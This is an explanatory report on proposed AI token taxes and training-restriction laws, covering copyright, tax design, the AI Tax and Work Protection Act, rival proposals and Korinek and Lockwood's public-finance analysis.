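# Token taxes and training-restriction laws: proposals to charge for AI use and to control what AI is trained on

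## Tokens, training and copyright: what the proposals act on

Lawmakers, economists and creators' groups have proposed token taxes and training-restriction laws in response to generative AI, software that produces text, images or music on request. A token tax would charge for the use of an AI model. A training-restriction law would let authors, or people whose personal data a company holds, refuse or license the use of their material to train one. Both kinds of proposal start from the fact that companies build these models from enormous quantities of human work, often without the owners' permission.

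### Training and inference

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which engineers set through training. They first collect material such as web pages, books and computer code, which requires copying each work onto the company's machines. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives an example from a lawsuit against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic bought some books in print and converted them to digital files, and it downloaded others from pirate sites. Engineers then remove duplicates and stray web code from the collection, usually making further copies in the process. A program called a tokenizer cuts the cleaned text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a number.

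During training, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the company has a file of parameters. The file is not a collection of the works, although models can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in the training text. Companies repeat all or part of this process for each new version.

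Inference means running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a request. A tokenizer splits the customer's request into tokens, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the company's servers count the tokens in both the request and the answer. One tokenizer might split the sentence "Lawmakers tax tokenizers." into six tokens: "Law", "makers", "tax", "token", "izers" and the full stop. Another might keep "Lawmakers" whole and produce five, since each model family has its own tokenizer.

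OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bills customers by token count, with separate rates for input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the company has already processed and stored, such as a long document about which a customer asks several questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a developer sends it a report of 3,000 tokens and receives a summary of 1,000, the input costs 2.4 cents (3,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000) and the output costs 4 cents, for a total of 6.4 cents. If the report came from the cache, at $0.20 per million tokens, the input would cost 0.06 cents.

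Not all AI use is priced per token. Anthropic also includes the same model in its subscription plans, and OpenAI charges five cents a minute for live voice conversation and $10 per thousand web searches, according to its *Flagship models* price list. Still, the token is the closest thing the industry has to a common unit of usage. *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (Rosalsky, 2026) describes economists using token counts to follow the spread of AI through the economy. Supporters of a tax argue in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers, so a government could tax the unit they track.

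### What copyright covers

Copyright gives the creator of an original work control over certain uses of its expression, meaning the particular words, images or notes. Anyone may use its facts, ideas and style. For example, a biographer owns the sentences of a biography but not the dates in it, and a novelist may write in another novelist's style. The Congressional Research Service notes that an AI-generated song in a performer's style and simulated voice might not infringe any copyright, because it doesn't copy the music or lyrics of a particular song, though it might break state laws that protect a person's voice or likeness.

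US law gives the copyright owner six exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, to prepare derivative works from it, to distribute copies, to perform it publicly, to display it publicly and, for sound recordings, to perform it publicly by digital audio transmission. These rights cover copying or adapting a work's expression and presenting it to the public, but not learning from it. Readers mostly take facts, ideas and style from a book, and copyright does not protect these. A law student may read twenty textbooks and write a competing one without owing their authors anything beyond the price of the books.

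Training raises copyright questions because a computer, unlike a human reader, must copy a book to process it. According to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, US copyright owners have filed more than 150 lawsuits against AI companies, generally alleging infringement of the reproduction right. The companies' defence is fair use, a doctrine that makes some copying without permission lawful. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Judges have so far accepted the defence for training on books in two generative-AI cases and rejected it in a case about a legal research tool. Some advocates of licensing would avoid the fair-use question by creating a "learnright", a new exclusive right over AI training itself, so that an owner's claim would no longer depend on whether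 a copy was made.

### Excise taxes, VAT and taxes on profits

An excise tax falls on the sale or use of one particular thing, such as petrol or cigarettes. It can be specific, meaning a fixed sum per unit, or ad valorem, meaning a percentage of the price. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, by the tax reporter Leddy, describes a specific tax from August 2026, a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas to charge large data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. The investor Tom Steyer also proposed a specific tax, a fraction of a cent per unit of data, during the 2026 campaign for governor of California. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes an ad valorem token tax, charged as a markup on the provider's token bill. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents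 on each dollar it billed.

The choice matters because token prices differ so much. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, a quarter of the Claude Fable 5.2 rates. The table applies two invented tax rates to the request worked out above, assuming for simplicity that both companies' tokenizers give the same count.

| 3,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
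|---|---|---|
| Bill before tax | $0.0640 | $0.0160 |
| Ad valorem tax of 10% | $0.0064 | $0.0016 |
| Specific tax of $1 per million tokens | $0.0040 | $0.0040 |
| Specific tax as a share of the bill | 6.25% | 25% |

A specific tax is therefore highest relative to price on cheap models. On cached input to Claude Fable 5.2, a tax of $1 per million tokens would be five times the price. Receipts from the two forms of tax also diverge as prices change. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than the previous version, a cut that would have reduced receipts per token by a fifth under an ad valorem tax and left them unchanged under a specific tax.

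Value-added tax (VAT) covers most goods and services, and sellers collect it at each stage of the supply chain. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The United States does not have one. If the rate is 20%, a cloud company that rents computers to an AI company for $100 adds $20 of VAT. The AI company sells subscriptions to households for $300 and adds $60. It subtracts the $20 it has already paid and sends the tax office $40. Together with the cloud company's $20, the tax office receives $60, which is 20% of what the households paid before tax. If the subscriber is a law firm, the firm reclaims the $60 and charges VAT on its own fees, so the tax falls on final consumption.

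An ordinary excise tax has no such refund. A law firm that paid excise on its tokens would pass the cost on in its fees, and the tax would feed into the prices of everything businesses make with AI unless the legislature exempted business inputs. Designers of token taxes disagree about whether to exempt them. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final use and exempt sales between businesses, while Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that its tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. Under either design, the company that remits the tax may recover some of it by raising prices. Economists call the share it recovers the pass-through.

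A profits tax, such as the US corporate income tax, applies to a company's revenue minus its costs. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A company with $10 billion of token sales and $12 billion of costs would owe nothing under a profits tax but $1 billion under a 10% token tax. A compute tax would charge for the computation or the hardware, whatever the company sold, so it could fall on training as well as inference.

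### How the two kinds of proposal relate

Both kinds of proposal respond to the complaint that a few firms will profit from the work of a great many people. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a US research group, warns that a powerful few could profit from centuries of accumulated human knowledge now contained in AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to take half the equity of certain AI companies for a public fund, arguing that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The novelist David Baldacci made the complaint about his own work, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that discovering an AI system could imitate his storylines felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had ever created, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will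 tackle AI copyright questions*.

A token tax applies at inference, each time a company sells a model's output. The money goes to the government, and the tax gives no one the power to refuse AI training or use. A licensing right applies at training, and gives the owners of particular works both the money and the power to refuse. These measures can benefit different people. An office clerk who loses a job to AI may never have published anything covered by copyright, and would gain from a jobs program funded by a token tax but not from a licence fee. A novelist whose books helped train the model could well gain from the licence fee but not from the jobs program.

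The two mechanisms are separate, so a company could owe under one and not the other. The US Copyright Office has found that developers have trained some AI systems only on licensed or public-domain works. A company that sold access to such a system would satisfy a licensing law but still owe a token tax. Another company might train on unlicensed books and release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run on their own machines. The licensing law would apply to it in full, but it would owe no tax charged at the point of sale because there would be no sale.

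### Proposals and enacted laws in late 2026

No government appears to have enacted a token tax by December 2026. The most concrete proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and other members of the U.S. House introduced on August 6. Fortune (2026) reported that the tax rate would rise with unemployment. Other Democrats have proposed taxing data centers or ending their tax breaks. One expert told Leddy, in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, that congressional Republicans have been largely quiet on new AI taxes. McElroy (2026) reported in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* that a think tank in Britain had raised the idea of taxing AI tokens to help fill a gap in the public finances.

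Legislators have done more about training, though mostly outside the United States and mostly before the present models existed. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, meaning analysis by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. Japan adopted a broader exception in 2018, which has no opt-out but does not cover uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The US Congress has passed no law on whether companies may train on copyrighted works. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills that would impose liability for unlicensed training. It also lists the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and the CLEAR Act, which would require companies to disclose the copyrighted works they used. Giella reports that the White House opposes legislation that would pre-empt the courts on fair use, although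 it has asked Congress to consider a voluntary system of collective licensing. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

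## The case for taxing tokens

Supporters of a token tax point out that a US employer owes payroll tax on every wage it pays but none on an AI service that does the same job. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, calls this "functionally a tax break" for automation. The op-ed also argues that the companies profiting from layoffs should pay for new jobs, and that the tax is practical because those companies already measure the use of their models for billing. Ten weeks after it appeared, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most detailed token tax now before Congress.

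### Wages and payroll taxes

An employer that pays a worker $60,000 a year also owes $4,590 for its share of Social Security and Medicare tax, which is 7.65% of wages. If an AI service could do the job for $10,000, the employer would save the $50,000 difference plus the $4,590 in tax. Income tax would not offset this tax advantage, because a business can deduct both wages and AI subscriptions from its taxable profit.

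Economists and lawyers have proposed robot taxes as a remedy. Irwin and colleagues treat the token tax as one form of robot tax, which they define as a tax meant to bring the rate on automated labour close to the rate on human labour. Governments generally tax capital more lightly than wages to encourage investment. Irwin and colleagues argue that this stops being efficient once capital performs the labour, since a company may then choose a model over a person partly for the tax saving. Bill Gates made a similar argument in August 2026, when he called for taxes on tokens and robots. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he said the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

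The proposed rates would close only part of the gap. Casar's bill starts at 3% of an AI company's revenue. If the company passed the whole tax on to the employer in the example, the $10,000 service would cost $300 more, while the employer would save $4,590 in payroll tax. Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* proposes 10%, on the ground that employers pay roughly that much in payroll taxes. (They pay unemployment insurance on top of the 7.65%.) That rate would add $1,000. Matching the payroll tax saving would take a rate of about 46%, and even then the employer would still save $50,000.

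A token tax would therefore sway decisions mainly where a person and a model cost about the same. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, the sponsors claim only that the bill would help to cancel out the tax break.

Casar accepts that a tax may slow the adoption of AI by large companies, but he sees this as partly a benefit because a delay in layoffs would give workers more time to adapt. He also expects an economy with more high-wage jobs to do better in the long run. He responds to the objection that a tax would help China by saying he is not interested in a race that American and Chinese workers would both lose.

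### Public revenue and the cost of the transition

Taxes on labour, such as payroll and income taxes, also raise about three-quarters of federal tax revenue, according to Ramzanali. If AI moved income from wages to the owners of capital, revenue would fall, because US law taxes capital more lightly. The economy could then grow while the tax base shrank.

Irwin and colleagues support this argument with a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Let α be the share of national income that goes to capital, and let ε measure how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks as the tax rate rises. The most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is then:

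(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

The numerator is labour's share of income, and the denominator accounts for people working less when the tax rate rises. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40% of income, the ceiling is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46% of GDP. If capital takes 80%, the ceiling falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 18%. As capital's share approaches 100%, the ceiling approaches zero, and no increase in the tax rate on wages can make up the difference.

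The formula gives shares of GDP, not sums of money, so in this example an economy two and a half times as large would raise about the same amount under the lower ceiling. The fiscal case for new taxes is therefore strongest if AI takes over a large part of wages without a comparable rise in output. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming, and Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a consumption tax.

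High employment might not return soon enough for the people who lose their jobs. Irwin and colleagues cite Engels' Pause, the period from 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, who lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Weinberg argues that even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, the new jobs will probably go to different people at different times, and those who lose out will need extended unemployment benefits while they retrain.

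Ramzanali argues that AI companies should pay for this because the public has already paid for much of the AI boom. Decades of government research preceded it, and in 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of Casar's bill, adds that companies trained their models on human work, so workers deserve a share of the profits. These are reasons to collect more from technology companies, but not all of them support a tax on tokens. The five companies earn much of their money from other businesses, such as advertising and online retail, and Congress could end the tax breaks instead.

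In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, the interviewer asked Casar why he did not simply raise corporate taxes, which many economists consider more efficient. Casar replied that revenue from an AI tax would grow as AI took more jobs, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. The tax would also bring in money while AI companies were still making losses, and employers could begin layoffs well before those companies turned a profit.

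Supporters also present the tax as insurance. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backs the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers. That holds only if AI sales also stay small, because companies would owe the tax even on sales to customers who keep all their staff.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

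Casar introduced the bill, H.R. 10044, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Jacobs of California. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, joined them two weeks later. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, which handles tax law.

The bill would place an annual excise tax on certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can serve as the basis for many products. It would exclude some research and nonprofit uses. Under the bill before the U.S. Congress, each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

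- **Token amount:** 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models processed.
- **Transaction amount:** 3% of what it received for AI services, plus 3% of certain dealings with related companies.

These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower. The token amount, 2% of token value, is larger than 3% of revenue only when token value is more than 1.5 times revenue. The table shows three invented companies, on the assumption that the Treasury would accept list prices as fair market value and would not count advertising income as payment for AI.

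| Company | Value of tokens | AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all its tokens at list price | $1,000m | $1,000m | $20m | $30m | $30m |
| Sells flat-rate subscriptions to heavy users | $1,800m | $1,000m | $36m | $30m | $36m |
| Runs a free chatbot with advertising | $500m | $0 | $10m | $0 | $10m |

A company that sells its tokens at list price would thus pay a 3% tax on revenue. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a levy of the same size on revenue from model use and called it a "reasonable solution", although it was against his economic interest. The token measure matters for companies whose customers use tokens worth far more than they pay. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month for Claude Fable 5.2 and uses 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. At the list prices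 of $8 and $40 per million, those tokens are worth $240. If this were the average subscriber, the company would owe $4.80 a month per subscriber under the token measure and $3 under the revenue measure.

Casar told the Times that he chose two measures, tokens and revenue, to stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. If a company stopped quoting token prices and sold completed tasks instead, for instance, the tax office would have trouble valuing the tokens but could still see the revenue. This partly answers Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, who doubts in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* that anyone can say what one token is. The token measure covers the opposite case, in which a software company includes AI in a larger package and attributes almost none of the price to it.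 Casar's op-ed in May paired tokens with computing power, which the bill replaces with revenue.

The size of the tax depends on which tokens count. The summary of the bill refers to tokens processed, which would ordinarily include both requests and answers, while Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the tax base as input tokens. For the subscriber above, input makes up $160 of the $240, so a tax on input alone would come to $3.20 a month, slightly more than the $3 under the revenue measure.

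Both percentages rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics figure. U-4 includes the usual count of the unemployed plus discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. Casar's model in the op-ed was the Universal Service Fund, a telephone levy that regulators adjust every quarter to raise enough to meet its goal.

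The tax rate would respond to unemployment from any cause. When the pandemic pushed the standard US unemployment rate above 14% in April 2020, this rule would have raised the tax on AI companies. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a pandemic but probably not an ordinary recession. Supporters can reply that people out of work need jobs whatever the cause, but that would make the tax a general source of money for unemployment relief and weaken the claim that it ties the remedy to harm caused by AI.

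U-4 could also miss some of the harm, because a translator who moves from a full-time job to part-time work at lower pay still counts as employed. The bill would give the Bureau $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, including reduced hours and pay, but the tax rate would not depend on the results.

Open-weight models need a separate rule, because a company that runs one on its own machines buys no tokens. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. If an insurer processed 10 billion tokens a month on its own servers, and a hosting company would charge $2 per million for the same service, the tokens would be worth $20,000 a month and a 2% tax would come to $400. It would be harder to decide whether the insurer used the model to cut its workforce costs, particularly if it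 laid no one off but hired fewer people than it otherwise would have.

All of the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, whose name recalls the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. State and local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants in 17 areas, including child care, housing, infrastructure and local news. Jobs funded by the grants would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with health coverage comparable to federal employees' and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the fund each year could go to existing federal training programs. Casar prefers jobs to cash payments because, he says, Americans want to contribute, and he calls a small universal basic income "dystopic". He compares offering only retraining during mass unemployment to giving swimming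 lessons on the Titanic.

### A fixed charge, a lockbox and a tax on final use

In May 2026, the investor and television personality Mark Cuban proposed a simpler tax, charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, whatever the model. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, describes it as closer to a sales tax and reports that Cuban would exempt open-source models and inference on personal devices to avoid holding back innovation. The insurer in the earlier example would presumably owe nothing. Cuban regards self-hosted AI as experimentation worth protecting, while Casar would tax it when it replaces workers.

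CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* reports that Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, and a lower rate would require more. He also argues that taxing every token would push operators of large models to become more efficient.

Weinberg is the founder of DuckDuckGo, a search company that offers AI features and that he says would be willing to pay the tax. He proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges, which the leading AI companies would presumably collect. His main contribution is the argument for collecting the money before deciding exactly how to spend it. Every plan he has seen fixes the spending in advance, but no one yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest, or when. He would start collecting now, hold the money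 in a "lockbox" outside the general budget, limited by law to supporting displaced workers, and let Congress settle the details later.

On $50 billion of token sales, Weinberg's surcharge would put $5 billion a year into the fund. Any later Congress could pass a law to open a lockbox. Casar's trust fund has the same weakness, but it would start paying grants early, so its recipients would have a reason to defend it.

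Irwin and colleagues would collect their surcharge at the point of sale and only on final use, so a household that subscribes to a chatbot would pay it, but a company that buys one to answer its customers would not. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt, to protect small domestic firms. Irwin and colleagues suggest that governments could phase the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels", whereas Weinberg advises starting now.

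The exemption for business use follows standard tax economics, which favours taxing what people consume over taxing what firms use in production. It also removes much of the connection with payroll taxes. An employer who replaces a $60,000 worker with an AI service is a business customer, so the service would not be taxed and the employer would keep the payroll saving. Irwin and colleagues describe robot taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but their own version would do this only where households buy a service such as tutoring directly from an AI company instead of from a person. Their proposal is better understood as a way to raise revenue. Tom Steyer's tax on large-scale corporate use fits the argument about wages much better.

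Irwin and colleagues also argue that taxing tokens would help poorer countries raise revenue from AI. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and most advanced chips are in a few rich countries. A tax on profits or data centers would therefore bring little to countries that only buy AI, and companies can move profits and computing to places with low taxes. If the tax were based on the customer's location, Argentina would collect it on tokens that an AI company bills to someone in Argentina, wherever the computer is. Tax offices would need to be able to check the companies' token counts, so they propose a system of audits.

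They also make a political argument for acting early. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after them. Irwin and colleagues fear that governments relying on AI revenue would behave the same way, and want the tax in place before that happens. But a token tax is a form of AI revenue. The argument gives workers a reason to secure legal protections while they still have leverage, whether or not those include a token tax.

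Other Democrats, including Steyer and Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow, have also proposed token taxes. Steyer would pay the proceeds into a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill that would tax digital advertising, the "excess profits" of AI firms and AI use, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports. Kelly would measure AI use by the data that models generate, which seems to leave out the text that customers send in. The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks, and its fund would begin with a $30 billion appropriation to be repaid over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

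### Fixed sums and percentages compared

Cuban proposes a specific tax, charged per token, while Casar, Weinberg, and Irwin and colleagues all propose ad valorem taxes, charged as a percentage of the price. The next table applies three of these proposals to a million tokens, three-quarters of them input, on an expensive model and a cheaper one. It uses the upper limit of Cuban's tax.

| One million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
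|---|---|---|
| Bill before tax | $16.00 | $4.00 |
| Cuban: 50 cents per million tokens | $0.50 (3.1%) | $0.50 (12.5%) |
| H.R. 10044: 3% of revenue | $0.48 | $0.12 |
| Weinberg: 10% of the bill | $1.60 | $0.40 |

Cuban's tax and Casar's come to almost the same amount on the expensive model, but Cuban's is four times as high on the cheaper one. In general, a 50-cent tax exceeds a 10% tax when the average price is below $5 per million tokens, and exceeds a 3% tax when it is below about $16.67.

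A fixed charge can also sharply raise the cost of AI agents, which work through many steps and reread the same material at each one. A task on Claude Fable 5.2 that uses 900,000 cached tokens, 50,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $0.18 plus $0.40 plus $2.00, or $2.58. Cuban's tax would add 19% to that bill if it counted cached tokens, compared with 3.1% for the mix in the table.

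This also complicates Cuban's efficiency argument. A fixed charge encourages companies to use fewer tokens, but it is the same for small and large models, and a small model generally uses much less computing per token. A company might save tax by sending a task to a large model that finishes in fewer tokens, even if the small model would have used less electricity. A percentage tax would track computing use more closely, to the extent that prices reflect the cost of computing.

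Another objection, carried in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, is that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax would soon become "confiscatory". That figure is plausible only for the price of a given level of ability, since the latest Claude Fable model costs just 20% less per token than the one before. The objection still applies if prices fall more slowly. If the price of a million tokens from the cheaper model fell tenfold, from $4 to 40 cents, Cuban's 50-cent tax would be larger than the bill, and Congress would have to keep cutting the rate. A percentage tax would not need these cuts, but its revenue would fall unless customers bought ten times as many tokens.

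The surcharge that Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage of the bill, so it would fall if AI companies cut their prices. They overlook this when they argue that a token tax is a steadier measure of the work AI displaces than a tax on computation. In their example, a model writes a website in 1,000 tokens, and an improvement then halves the computation it needs. They argue that a compute tax would fall by half while the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but if the company passed on its savings and halved the price, their surcharge would halve too. The same is true of H.R. 10044, where both measures are sums of money.

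## The case against a token tax, and the taxes its critics prefer

Some critics of the token tax want Congress to leave AI use untaxed. Others would tax only household purchases of AI, or would tax AI companies' revenue, computers or profits. The best choice depends on the purpose of the tax, and Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers asked "which tax?" before deciding what the tax was for. Gordon and Patel expect a special tax on AI to slow its adoption but raise too little to make much difference to the national debt.

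### Leaving AI use untaxed

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes taxing firms simply for using AI. Its *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a column written for a South Korean newspaper, argues that a company would owe more tax the more it used AI to reduce waste, develop products or serve customers, and compares this to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution. ITIF thinks small firms would suffer most, because large technology companies can absorb higher costs. It adds that South Korea's problem is slow productivity growth in services and smaller businesses, where AI needs to spread faster.

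ITIF accepts that governments may need more revenue, although it calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax receipts dropped. It would raise the money by broadening existing consumption taxes and reducing tax breaks, and would help displaced workers through training incentives and wage insurance.

The column does not estimate how much AI use a given tax would prevent, which would depend heavily on the rate. If a shop spends $500 a month on AI services and the seller passes on the whole tax, a 3% tax costs the shop $15 a month and a 10% tax costs it $50. An extra $15 a month would deter few buyers. The exemption for small companies that Irwin and colleagues propose would not answer ITIF's point, because it covers small sellers of AI. A small shop that bought from a large provider would still face the higher price.

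Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, makes the same argument about countries, warning in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that a tax would slow AI development in the United States or push it elsewhere. A tax on sales to American customers, wherever the seller is based, would give companies no reason to move, but it would still make AI more expensive for American businesses than for their foreign competitors. Some Republicans are more open to the idea, including Senator Josh Hawley, who called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

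*A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, opposes a tax on data center operators or all AI users, which would probably be based on the number of tokens. The foundation calls this a compute tax, although the version charged to users would be a token tax. It argues that governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, whereas reducing AI use would slow progress in medicine and engineering. It also argues that nobody knows enough about a future with little human labour to rewrite the tax code for it now.

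Reason's position is less absolute than ITIF's. If labour income shrank, it would consider consumption taxes, including a tax on AI services when consumers buy them. It takes this distinction from Korinek and Lockwood, the economists whose formula Irwin and colleagues use.

### Final use and business inputs

Suppose a software company needs a manual translated. An AI service charges $100, a translator charges $104, and both would do the job equally well, so the company chooses AI. If the government imposes a 10% tax on business use of AI and the provider passes it on, the AI translation costs $110, so the company hires the translator. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the economy uses $104 of resources for a job that could have been done for $100.

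A tax on the finished software would not have this effect. It would add the same amount to the price however the company translated the manual, so the company would still choose the cheaper method, though some customers might buy less software.

This is an example of a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax households on what they earn or consume, without changing the relative prices firms pay for their inputs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the result to AI. They would tax a household's chatbot subscription but exempt the same model when a factory uses it.

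Taxes on sales between businesses also accumulate. If an AI company sells $100 of tokens to a software firm, which uses them to make a tool that it sells to a law firm for $200, a 10% tax on each sale comes to $30. A single company that did both jobs would owe only $20. *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood's (2026) shorter version for general readers, gives this as a reason to exempt sales between businesses altogether. A VAT avoids the problem by refunding the tax on inputs.

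An exemption needs a way to tell the two kinds of customer apart, which is hard when a freelance designer may use one subscription to write invoices and plan a holiday. A VAT generally handles this by giving refunds only to registered businesses. The United States has no VAT, though state sales taxes could partly serve the same purpose.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood's advice depends on how far AI has changed the economy. In their first stage, AI takes over much of the work and labor's share of income falls, but people still do most of the consuming. In the second, AI systems also absorb most of the output, for example by reinvesting it in data centers and power plants. Korinek and Lockwood do not claim that either stage is certain. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and they state in their article that the company had no input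 into the analysis.

In the first stage, taxes on wages gradually stop working. Korinek and Lockwood derive their formula for the most that such taxes can raise from a standard model in which output depends on capital, K, and labour, L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here A is productivity and α is capital's share of income. In the model, the capital stock is fixed and people work less as the tax rate on wages, τ, rises, with labour, L, proportional to (1 − τ)^ε. Output is then proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)). It falls proportionally less than labour because each hour of work becomes more valuable as labour grows scarcer, and the higher wage makes up part of the lost tax base.

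Tax revenue is the tax rate times labour's share of output, or τ × (1 − α) × Y. It is highest when

τ = 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Multiplying this rate by labour's share, 1 − α, gives the maximum revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5 and capital receiving a third of income, roughly its share today, the revenue-maximising tax rate on wages is 75%, which raises 50% of output. If capital receives 90%, that rate rises to 95% but the revenue falls to 9.5% of output. US governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. On these assumptions, no tax on wages could raise that much once capital's share passed about 71%.

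These are upper limits that no government would want to reach. In the same model, a 75% tax in the first case would shrink output by 37%. The useful result is the direction of change, which is why Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing consumption.

A consumption tax with a constant rate works like a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the rate is 25%, a person with $100 to spend gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from a salary or from shares. The tax therefore reaches the owners of AI companies when they spend their gains. It does not reduce the reward for saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend the money. Some object that consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households, which save less. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax spending progressively, by applying rising rates to each person's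 income minus savings, and can use the revenue to pay for transfers.

A token tax on final use fits this stage because it is a consumption tax, but it covers only what households spend directly on AI. When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the value appears in the price of a policy. A VAT on insurance would capture that value, but a token tax that exempts businesses would miss it. The token tax is therefore a small part of the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood have in mind.

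Their paper gives only weak support to an extra AI tax at present. For today's economy, they recommend taxing most consumer goods at the same rate, which would mean applying ordinary VAT or sales tax to chatbots. Higher rates on particular goods become more useful when labour matters less, and they suggest taxing some goods more heavily, including digital services that are easy to monitor.

#### Why compute taxes belong to the second stage

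A compute tax on hardware would make data centers more expensive to build. In the first stage, this would discourage investment that would eventually benefit consumers. Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and they would use it at that stage only if consumption taxes could not raise enough revenue.

In the second stage, a consumption tax would miss most of the economy's output because people would consume little of it. The owners of that output might already have everything they want, or AI systems might control the resources. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing the AI systems' capital, including computers. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree for later.

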